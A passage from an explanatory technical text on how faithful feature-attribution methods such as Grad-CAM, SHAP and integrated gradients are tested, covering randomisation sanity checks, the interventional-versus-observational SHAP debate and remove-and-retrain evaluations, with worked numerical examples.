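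Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which Rudin considers misleading. A method that gives every class the same map can do so even for a model that is always wrong. A reader who sees the dog highlighted in the map for "husky", but never sees the map for "flute", may conclude that both the method and the model work when neither does.

### Maps for two classes of the same image

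Two classes can legitimately have the same heat map. In the wolf model described above, the evidence for "husky" is the score for "wolf" with its sign reversed. For the husky on snow, the attributions for "wolf" are 3 for snow and 1 for pointed ears, and those for "husky" are −3 and −1. Both explanations are exact, but a heat map that shows only the size of each attribution is identical for the two classes.

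In a network with a thousand classes, the scores are not mirror images of each other, so one would expect the maps to differ more. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on methods from the Grad-CAM family. For each image they made one map for the network's top class and one for its second choice, and took the top 5% of pixels in each. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are these two sets and each contains $k$ pixels, then

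$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM passed on only one of the four networks, DenseNet-201. When Williamson and his co-authors switched from the last convolutional layer to the final normalisation layer, Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet-201 too, as did three of the other four existing methods. The test used only images that the networks had classified correctly, and the second class may be a close relative of the first, such as another breed of dog, so some of the overlap could be accurate.

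Their own method, CASE, finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the class in question. It then removes the part of the class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of those three. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but its maps did not always identify the pixels that mattered most to the model's confidence. On VGG-19, masking the pixels that CASE selected lowered the confidence by 0.132 on average, while masking those selected by LayerCAM, which had failed the test, lowered it by 0.154. Evidence that supports two classes can contribute a lot to the model's confidence without explaining why the model preferred one to the other.

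### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the class. Their two tests compare the maps from a properly trained network with those from a network that has not learned the task.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The researchers computed a map, randomised the layer nearest the output, and computed the map again. They continued towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until nothing the network had learned was left, which took 17 stages for the image classifier Inception v3. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. If a map barely changes when the weights are randomised, it does not depend on what the network learned.

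In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a new network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same after the shuffling, it could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

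| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | The object's outline stays visible, but the signs change | The object's outline stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |

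Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but it replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU as it works backward. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's, also failed the first test.

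The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness. An edge detector has no training data and no access to the classifier, but it still outlines the dog in a photograph of a dog. A viewer who expects the classifier to use the dog may take the outline as confirmation that it does.

Adebayo and his co-authors used a very small network to show how edges can get into an attribution. It slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights $w$ across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if the unit at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient of the output $l(x)$ at a pixel away from the border is then

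$$\frac{\partial l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The gradient differs from one pixel to the next only if the pattern of active units around them differs. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, both change. This happens with random weights as well as learned ones, so an object's outline can appear in the map of an untrained network.

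### Objections to the randomisation tests

Part of the similarity came from how the researchers compared the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replying to an earlier version of the study, point out that its comparison ignored the signs of the attributions. The comparison also included pixels that integrated gradients sets to zero for any network. The method multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, most pixels therefore stay at zero after randomisation. The published study compares the maps with and without signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps from integrated gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

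The choice of images matters too. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing except the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for both a trained network and a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. This suggests that the method depends at least partly on the model, although the evidence consists of example maps rather than statistics over many pictures. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strict enough to rank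 methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a high score can even be a bad sign. A common measure of how alike two maps are, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two corresponding patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned pure noise would thus do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for some of their success in the test.

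A faithful map should also keep some of its structure, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, and the lake should stay unimportant in the map. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size. Binder and colleagues' result implies that, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group will at least match it only about 3% of the time. The outputs of some networks also barely change. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, and after the researchers randomised one of its late layers, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained closely related to the originals.

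Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation test with a removal test, in which they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. On the removal test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each unit's inputs. The researchers concede that blurring creates unusual images and that the removal test is also imperfect. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

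The disagreement may have another cause. In most photographs an accurate network relies on the main object, so a picture of the object's outline will do well in a removal test even if it depends little on the network's weights. For the husky on snow, an outline of the dog would look convincing but miss the snow that caused the error.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two fixes for the original test. One averages over several samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps for similarity. They report that both give more reliable results than the original.

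Researchers still use the original randomization test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a family of explanation methods, applies it while acknowledging Binder and colleagues' criticisms. Two of the new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, change a great deal when the last three layers of VGG-16 are randomized. A third, SplitLRP, hardly changes, because the signal it sends back through the network grows so large that changes in those layers make little difference. Sarpong and Commey still list guided backpropagation and the closely related deconvolution method as failing the test. The gradient and Grad-CAM pass, as do integrated gradients if the comparison keeps the signs. Guided backpropagation fails on standard images but can pass on tasks designed to separate trained from random networks.

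### Average maps for right and wrong predictions

If attributions reflect the model's reasons, one might hope they look different when the model is wrong. In *Underwhelming Generalization Improvements From Controlling Feature Attribution*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared average integrated-gradients maps for correct and incorrect predictions, using ten training runs of each kind of model.

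The task was to tell whether a synthetic image contained one or two crosses. During training, a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. The researchers swapped the corners in the test images, so a network that relied on the box would get them wrong, while one that counted the crosses would get them right. The average maps for right and wrong predictions on these images were obviously different.

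The chest X-rays had a similar misleading cue. In one dataset, 90% of the training images of patients with enlarged hearts came from one source, and in the test images the pattern was reversed. Viviano and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The misleading cue reduced the AUC from 0.93 to 0.70. In a second dataset, for pneumonia, the cue was the angle of the X-ray, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.20. Many predictions were therefore wrong, but they saw no obvious difference between the average maps for right and wrong predictions.

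This result does not show that the maps were unfaithful. The researchers discarded the signs, smoothed the maps and kept the upper half of the values before averaging over hundreds of patients, which could hide differences between individual cases. The networks may also have used the same regions each time. A network that identifies the source of an X-ray from the patient's shoulder uses the shoulder whether or not this leads to the right diagnosis, just as the wolf model uses snow for both wolves and huskies. The result is evidence against being able to spot wrong predictions from the general appearance of their maps.

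Viviano and colleagues also tried training networks to ignore everything outside the region an expert had marked. For pneumonia, one method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between the integrated-gradients maps and the marked regions fell from 0.05 to 0.02. They came to doubt that heat maps can reveal whether a model has learned a misleading feature. However, they measured how well the maps agreed with an expert's markings, and a faithful map of a badly trained network may not agree with those markings.

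### Why completeness is no protection

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, as the defective explanation of the wolf model showed. Integrated gradients and SHAP also satisfy completeness for any network, trained or not.

Suppose an untrained version of the wolf model has the random weights −2 for snow and 5 for pointed ears, plus a constant of 1. For the husky on snow its score is $-2 + 5 + 1 = 4$, compared with 1 at the all-zero baseline. Now take a rule that never examines the weights. It measures the strength $e_i$ of the edges in each part of the picture and divides the rise in the output in proportion:

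$$\phi_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}\,\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)$$

If the edges have a strength of 1 in the snow and 3 around the ears, the results are:

| | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline and at the input | −2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Rise to explain | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | snow 3, ears 1 | snow −2, ears 5 |
| Edge rule | snow 1, ears 3 | snow 0.75, ears 2.25 |

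All four pairs of attributions add up correctly. Integrated gradients describes both models exactly, though for the untrained model we learn only which random numbers it contains. The edge rule gives the ears 75% of the credit for both models, so its two heat maps would be identical after the usual scaling. It is also wrong about the trained model, where removing the snow lowers the score by 3, not 1. A randomisation test would reveal the problem with the edge rule, but checking the sum would not.

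### Explanatory inversion

An explanation can also closely match a model's output without describing how the model produced it. Rudin discusses models that predict whether a person released from prison will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model might predict the first model's output from race fairly accurately. The explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would still be false, since the first model did not use race. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system.

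Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, use the term "explanatory inversion" for attributions that follow what correlates with the output instead of what led to it. They test for it by adding a feature that the model had no chance to learn from. After training a model $M$, they insert into the test data

$$\tilde{x}_{\text{spur}} = \psi M(x) + \varepsilon$$

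where $\psi$ sets the strength of the correlation and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In an image version, a network learns to tell circles from squares, and the test images of squares then get a bright pixel in the top left corner. In a text version, the researchers insert an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into 95% of the sentences in one class.

They combine two measurements into an inversion score, for which 0 is ideal:

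$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1 - F)^2}{2}}$$

$F$ is higher when features with high attributions have large effects on the output. $R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the feature is perturbed. With the bright pixel, SHAP's inversion score rose from 46.4% to 62.8% and LIME's from 53.8% to 62.1%. With the extra word, SHAP's rose from 60.9% to 70.8%, while LIME's rose only from 58.0% to 58.5%. In a regression task with known relevant features, the similarity between SHAP's attributions for a neural network and the correct ones fell from 88.4% to 83.3%.

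The inversion score is hard to interpret, because a faithful method can have a high $R$. Removing the snow from the wolf model's picture lowers both the model's output and the snow's attribution by 3, so the exact attributions track the output perfectly, but the formula gives them a worse score for this. Tan and colleagues also interpret $R$ inconsistently. Their definition associates a higher value with less inversion, but their score treats it as more inversion.

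$F$ is also flawed because it can score a wrong explanation higher than the exact one. It averages the effects of removing each feature, weighted by the attributions, so the exact explanation of the wolf model scores $(3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1)/4 = 2.5$. An explanation that wrongly attributes all 4 points to the snow and none to the ears scores $(4 \times 3)/4 = 3$.

The bright pixel may affect the network's output even if no training image contained one, and an attribution that credits the pixel would then be accurate. Removing the pixel from each image and running the network again would show whether it has an effect. The experiments show that attributions shift when a correlated feature appears, but not how much of the shift is an error.

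Rudin's example is clearer, because the second model depends on the first one's outputs but still misrepresents how the first one produces them. A faithful explanation must depend on the model, since the same explanation can't be accurate for two models that reach their answers for an image in different ways, but this dependence is not sufficient. A program could seed a random-number generator with a network's weights, draw a positive number for each pixel and rescale the numbers so that they add up to the rise in the output. Its maps would satisfy completeness and change entirely whenever a weight changed, but they would not explain why the network made its prediction.

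## Explanations built and tested by removing features

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients run the model on altered versions of the input, as do the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Their results therefore depend on how the model handles these altered inputs, which are often out of distribution even when the original input is ordinary. For example, to calculate SHAP values for an image of a handwritten digit, a program keeps some of its pixels and takes the rest from other digit images. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows five of the resulting images, which are highly unrealistic.

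In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

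### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose that a dataset contains only two kinds of example, (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, and that two models fit it equally well:

$$f_A(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad f_B(x_1, x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$$

| Input | Occurs in the data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | −10 |

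Testing on this data cannot distinguish the models. SHAP explains the output for (1, 1) using the expected score $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of known features. There are two ways to fill in the unknown features.

One way is to vary them independently, so that an unknown feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the other feature is. For model B, knowing only that $x_1 = 1$ gives an expected score of $(11 + 1)/2 = 6$, and knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ gives $(-10 + 1)/2 = -4.5$. The score is 1 with both features known and 0.5 with neither. The SHAP values are therefore

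$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6 - 0.5) + (1 + 4.5)\big] = 5.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-4.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 6)\big] = -5$$

The other way is to respect the correlation in the data. If $x_1 = 1$, then $x_2$ must also be 1, so the expected score is 1 once either feature is known. Each feature gets $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)] = 0.25$. The result is the same for both models because this calculation never uses (1, 0) or (0, 1).

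| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Features vary independently | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| Features keep their correlation | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All four explanations satisfy completeness, since each pair adds up to $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about these two calculations for years. They call the first kind of SHAP value interventional, marginal or off-manifold, and the second observational, conditional or on-manifold. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data.

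The data and model A in the example come from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who argue for interventional values. Model A ignores $x_2$, yet the observational calculation gives $x_2$ half of the credit. Janzing and his co-authors trace this to a confusion between observing and intervening. If someone observes that $x_1 = 1$, they also learn something about $x_2$. If they type a 1 into the program as the value of $x_1$, the entry for $x_2$ stays as it was. An explanation of a program should describe the second situation, because the entries are what cause the output:

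$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

Here $do$ means setting the features in $S$ by hand, and the program draws the remaining features $X_{\bar{S}}$ from their usual distribution. The argument needs no assumptions about what causes what in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational expectations and approximated them by treating the features as independent, which was convenient. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is the right quantity, and they warn against replacing it with a closer estimate of the observational expectations.

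They also ran experiments on linear models, where interventional values came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution of a feature as its coefficient times its deviation from its mean, which is exactly the interventional SHAP value of a linear model. The experiments therefore compare how well two programs estimate a quantity that only one of them is designed to estimate, so they cannot settle the dispute.

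Frye and colleagues argue the opposite. Model B is model A plus $10(x_1 - x_2)$, and the extra term is zero for every example in the data. Whenever features are tightly related, one can add such terms without limit and change the interventional values at will, while the model behaves the same on all real inputs. The interventional calculation is also an uncontrolled test of the formula, because it runs the model on spliced inputs it wasn't trained on, where a neural network may do almost anything. Frye and colleagues consider this "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" the clearest reason to avoid interventional values.

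Frye and colleagues' main experiment is about detecting outliers. In 99% of 10,000 artificial examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest SHAP values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds when there was more. The observational error rate was far lower. The interventional explanations did worse because splicing creates new outliers. An ordinary example whose hidden value is 1 becomes a mixture when some of its features come from an example whose value is 0.

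This experiment is also limited, because the five features explain why the example is unusual, but the forest did not necessarily rely on exactly those five. The standard of correctness comes from the data, as it did in Yalcin and colleagues' tests with artificial strings. Another of Frye and colleagues' results also ties explanations to the data. For a perfect model, the observational value function becomes the probability of the label given the known features, $p(y \mid x_S)$, which does not depend on the model. They confirmed the connection by predicting from ten binary features whether people had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 models, one for every subset of the features, and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. These gains agreed with the observational values for a single model.

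Crediting features that a model does not directly use can still be valuable. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but the observational values for sex were similar for both networks. The fine-tuned network had stopped using the entry for sex, but it may have been inferring the same information from other entries. A developer could hide discrimination this way. But observational credit does not prove that a model uses a proxy. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation,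 it received observational credit because it correlates with the other features, even though it was not an input to the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each hypothetical applicant reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the feature that had the highest SHAP value. Applicants who followed the interventional ranking reduced their predicted risk much more than those who followed the observational one. That result is almost guaranteed, because interventional values describe the effect of resetting one feature and leaving the rest alone. A real applicant who changes one feature may change others with it. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The model was a lasso regression,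 which tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread the credit among correlated genes. But Chen and colleagues got a similar result with interventional values by switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the observational calculation.

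*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option that accounts for how the features affect each other in the world. Its values equal the interventional ones when a common cause produces the correlation between two features, and the observational ones when each feature influences the other. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_1$ to 1 also makes $x_2$ equal to 1, but setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and the values for model B are 3 and −2.5. The method therefore requires causal knowledge that people using a model often lack. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice between interventional and observational values as controversial.

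The argument for interventional values is stronger if the aim is a faithful explanation. Models A and B reach the answer 1 in different ways, so they need different explanations. The difference matters in practice if an input such as (1, 0) occurs, because model A will return 1 and model B will return 11. However, Frye and colleagues' objection remains serious for large neural networks. Interventional values mix the network's behavior on real inputs with its behavior on inputs that may never occur, and nobody can tell from the explanation how much each contributes.

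### What a drop in confidence reflects

The same difficulty affects tests of faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues hold that if accuracy falls when features are missing, one can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing when the aim is to explain one particular model. They argue that replacing the features clearly lowered the model's confidence, and that this drop is a fact about the model as it is. If the ablated input had been in distribution, the training data would have been different, and so would the model.

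They offer a different argument:

1. People expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence.
2. Explanations and tests that remove features depend on the model's outputs for ablated inputs.
3. A model trained in the usual way has had no data from which to learn what to do with such inputs, so its outputs there depend heavily on its initial weights, the random seed and other settings of the training process.
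4. Such explanations therefore reflect things that people do not expect them to reflect.

Hase and his co-authors call explanations of this kind "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a version of the language model BERT trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a program replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every ablated input is then the same single mask token, which is not in the dictionary. BERT saw mask tokens in its original training, when it learned to guess hidden words, but it was never trained to label them as positive or negative.

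Suppose two models, trained identically except for the random seed, both give "terrible" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If the first model gives the mask token a 0.90 probability of being negative, comprehensiveness is $0.98 - 0.90 = 0.08$. If the second gives it 0.30, comprehensiveness is $0.98 - 0.30 = 0.68$. The word looks unimportant in the first model and decisive in the second, although both have learned the same thing about it.

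Even if the argument holds, each score correctly describes how its model's output changes when a mask token replaces "terrible". The score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of how strongly the model has learned to associate the word with negative sentiment. The first premise is a suggestion about what people expect, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may interpret explanations differently. The third premise is a matter of degree, because the random seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs.

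### Five ways to remove a word

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, some ways of removing words should cause less trouble than others. Hase and colleagues compared five. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset) and to recognise the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2), using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) and measured how far accuracy fell. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between methods came from how the tokens were removed.

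| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model's attention mechanism ignores it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its place | One of the two best |
| Slice out | It disappears and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its numerical representation | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token for BERT on film reviews |
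| Marginalise | The model's predictions are averaged over likely substitutes | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

The poor result for the last method is surprising, because it was meant to produce realistic text, but it may reflect the measurement more than the method. Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for how familiar the inputs were to the model. If a language model fills in 80% of a film review, the result could be a normal review with the opposite opinion. The classifier would be right to change its answer, but the experiment would count this as an error.

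A more thorough solution is to include ablated inputs in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens and had the same label as the original. This method, which they call counterfactual training, raised BERT's accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement methods. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

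Faithfulness scores often got worse. Random search, one of the explanation methods tested, tries many random selections of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. Its comprehensiveness, on a scale where 100 is a complete loss of confidence, fell on every dataset reported in detail. The largest fall was from 55.78 to 31.62, on a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38 on SNLI. The negative score means the ordinary models were slightly more confident when given a fragment than the full text.

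Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when ablated inputs are out of distribution, because it is easier to find a selection of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. This is probably part of the reason for the 24-point fall, but counterfactual training also produces a different model, one trained on inputs with some words removed. That model may have learned to use several pieces of evidence where the original used one, so removing a few words would affect it less. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

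The results of Hase and colleagues also show how easily a search can exploit these tests. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons using the same amount of computation. Their own, more systematic search performed best overall. It starts from ten random selections and keeps any change that improves the score. Because it optimises the same score used to evaluate it, its success on an ordinary model could come from finding fragments to which the model responds oddly. They recommend using it with counterfactually trained models, which are less prone to this problem, but that is of little use to someone who has to explain an existing model without changing it.

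### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to train a new model for the test. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
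4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

They first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

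They then applied ROAR to three large collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods did much better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared scores and the other takes the variance of the scores.

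One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

The second possibility is a serious problem for judging faithfulness. Take model A from the earlier example, which returns $x_1$, and suppose the correct label is also $x_1$. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. ROAR removes $x_1$ and trains a new model, which learns to use $x_2$ instead and gets every answer right. The faithful explanation therefore gets the worst possible score, the same as an explanation that wrongly credits $x_2$. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more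 features until accuracy drops sharply. This can reveal that some features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

A fall in accuracy is not conclusive either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. If $Z$ stands for the model and the explanation method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the blurred map, then for a given image $X$

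$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, blurring cannot add information about the model. Nevertheless, it improved the ROAR score in 76 out of 81 comparisons. It did so in 78 out of 81 for ROAD, a later version of the test that was designed to remove some of its distortions.

The likely reason is that a blurred map removes connected areas, and a network can guess the contents of scattered missing pixels more easily than those of a large gap. A network retrained on bird photographs was 71% accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but 28% accurate with a random rectangle of the same total size removed, even though a random rectangle contains no information about any model. This may also help explain why the two successful methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiments did well, since those methods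 tended to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better than one with full information. Their proof uses two coin flips, with the first coin as the correct label. Suppose a model relies on the second coin. A faithful explanation marks the second coin and ROAR removes it, but the new model gets every answer right by using the first, so the explanation scores poorly. A fixed map that always marks the first coin gets the best possible score, whichever coin the model uses. ROAR penalises the faithful explanation here because the model's predictions are unreliable, since a model that relies on the second coin can only guess the label.

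### Keeping the important features instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why ROAR rates popular methods below random choice. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay until the end. These pixels count against the predicted class, but they can be very informative.

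In handwritten digits, for example, the downstroke of a 7 looks like a 1, so it may count as evidence against "7". When ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, the downstroke can remain in the sevens but disappear from the ones, where it is the main evidence for the correct answer. The new network can then learn that a lone downstroke means "7". Cai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that removing features in this order makes such shared features more informative.

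A feature can even raise the predicted class's raw score and still receive a negative attribution, because a classifier's probabilities depend on how the classes' scores compare. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0 without a certain feature. The probability of the first class is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$. If the feature adds 1 to the first score and 2 to the second, the scores become 3 and 2 and the probability drops to 0.73. The feature's attribution for the first class is therefore about −0.15.

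Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues think that conclusion came from comparing methods that keep the signs of the scores with methods that discard them. To stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also fine-tune it instead of training a new one. Their most restricted version trains only the final layer, which makes the test about 100 times faster than keeping pixels and retraining from scratch.

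An extended version of the paper (2025) gives the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a random choice of pixels and the second is for integrated gradients:

| Dataset | Remove the best pixels, retrain (lower is better) | Keep the best pixels, retrain (higher is better) | Keep the best pixels, fine-tune the final layer (higher is better) |
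|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6%, 97.0% | 78.6%, 99.0% | 32.9%, 96.5% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 63.3%, 79.5% | 63.3%, 83.9% | 19.1%, 31.6% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.2%, 60.7% | 60.2%, 72.0% | 15.3%, 36.3% |

Integrated gradients is worse than random in the first column and better in the other two. This is good evidence that ROAR's result depended on the order of removal, but weaker evidence that the new tests measure faithfulness. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to perform best, for theoretical reasons, and they treat the fact that it did as support for the tests. They also replace missing pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour it. They compare the methods with a random choice of pixels but not with an edge detector, whose maps might preserve enough of an object's outline for a network to recognise it.

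When most of the network is frozen, the frozen layers still receive images unlike any in their training. The original CIFAR10 network had an accuracy of 94.4%, so 31.6% is a large drop, and this mismatch may cause some of it. Retraining the whole network removes the mismatch but tests a different model. Cai and colleagues describe fine-tuning the final layer as a balance between the two.

Integrated gradients did not always do well in their tests. For two ImageNet classifiers, they measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most relevant pixels and one for removing them. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for Swin Transformer, where its maps were hardly better than random. One possible cause is that contributions cancel out along the straight path from the baseline. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0,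 0), the two features are equal all along the path, so the gradient is always zero and neither feature gets any credit. Yet changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the score for Swin Transformer to 30.1. The improvement came from sampling inputs away from the straight line, so a method can also fail by testing too few kinds of altered input.

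### Staying close to familiar inputs

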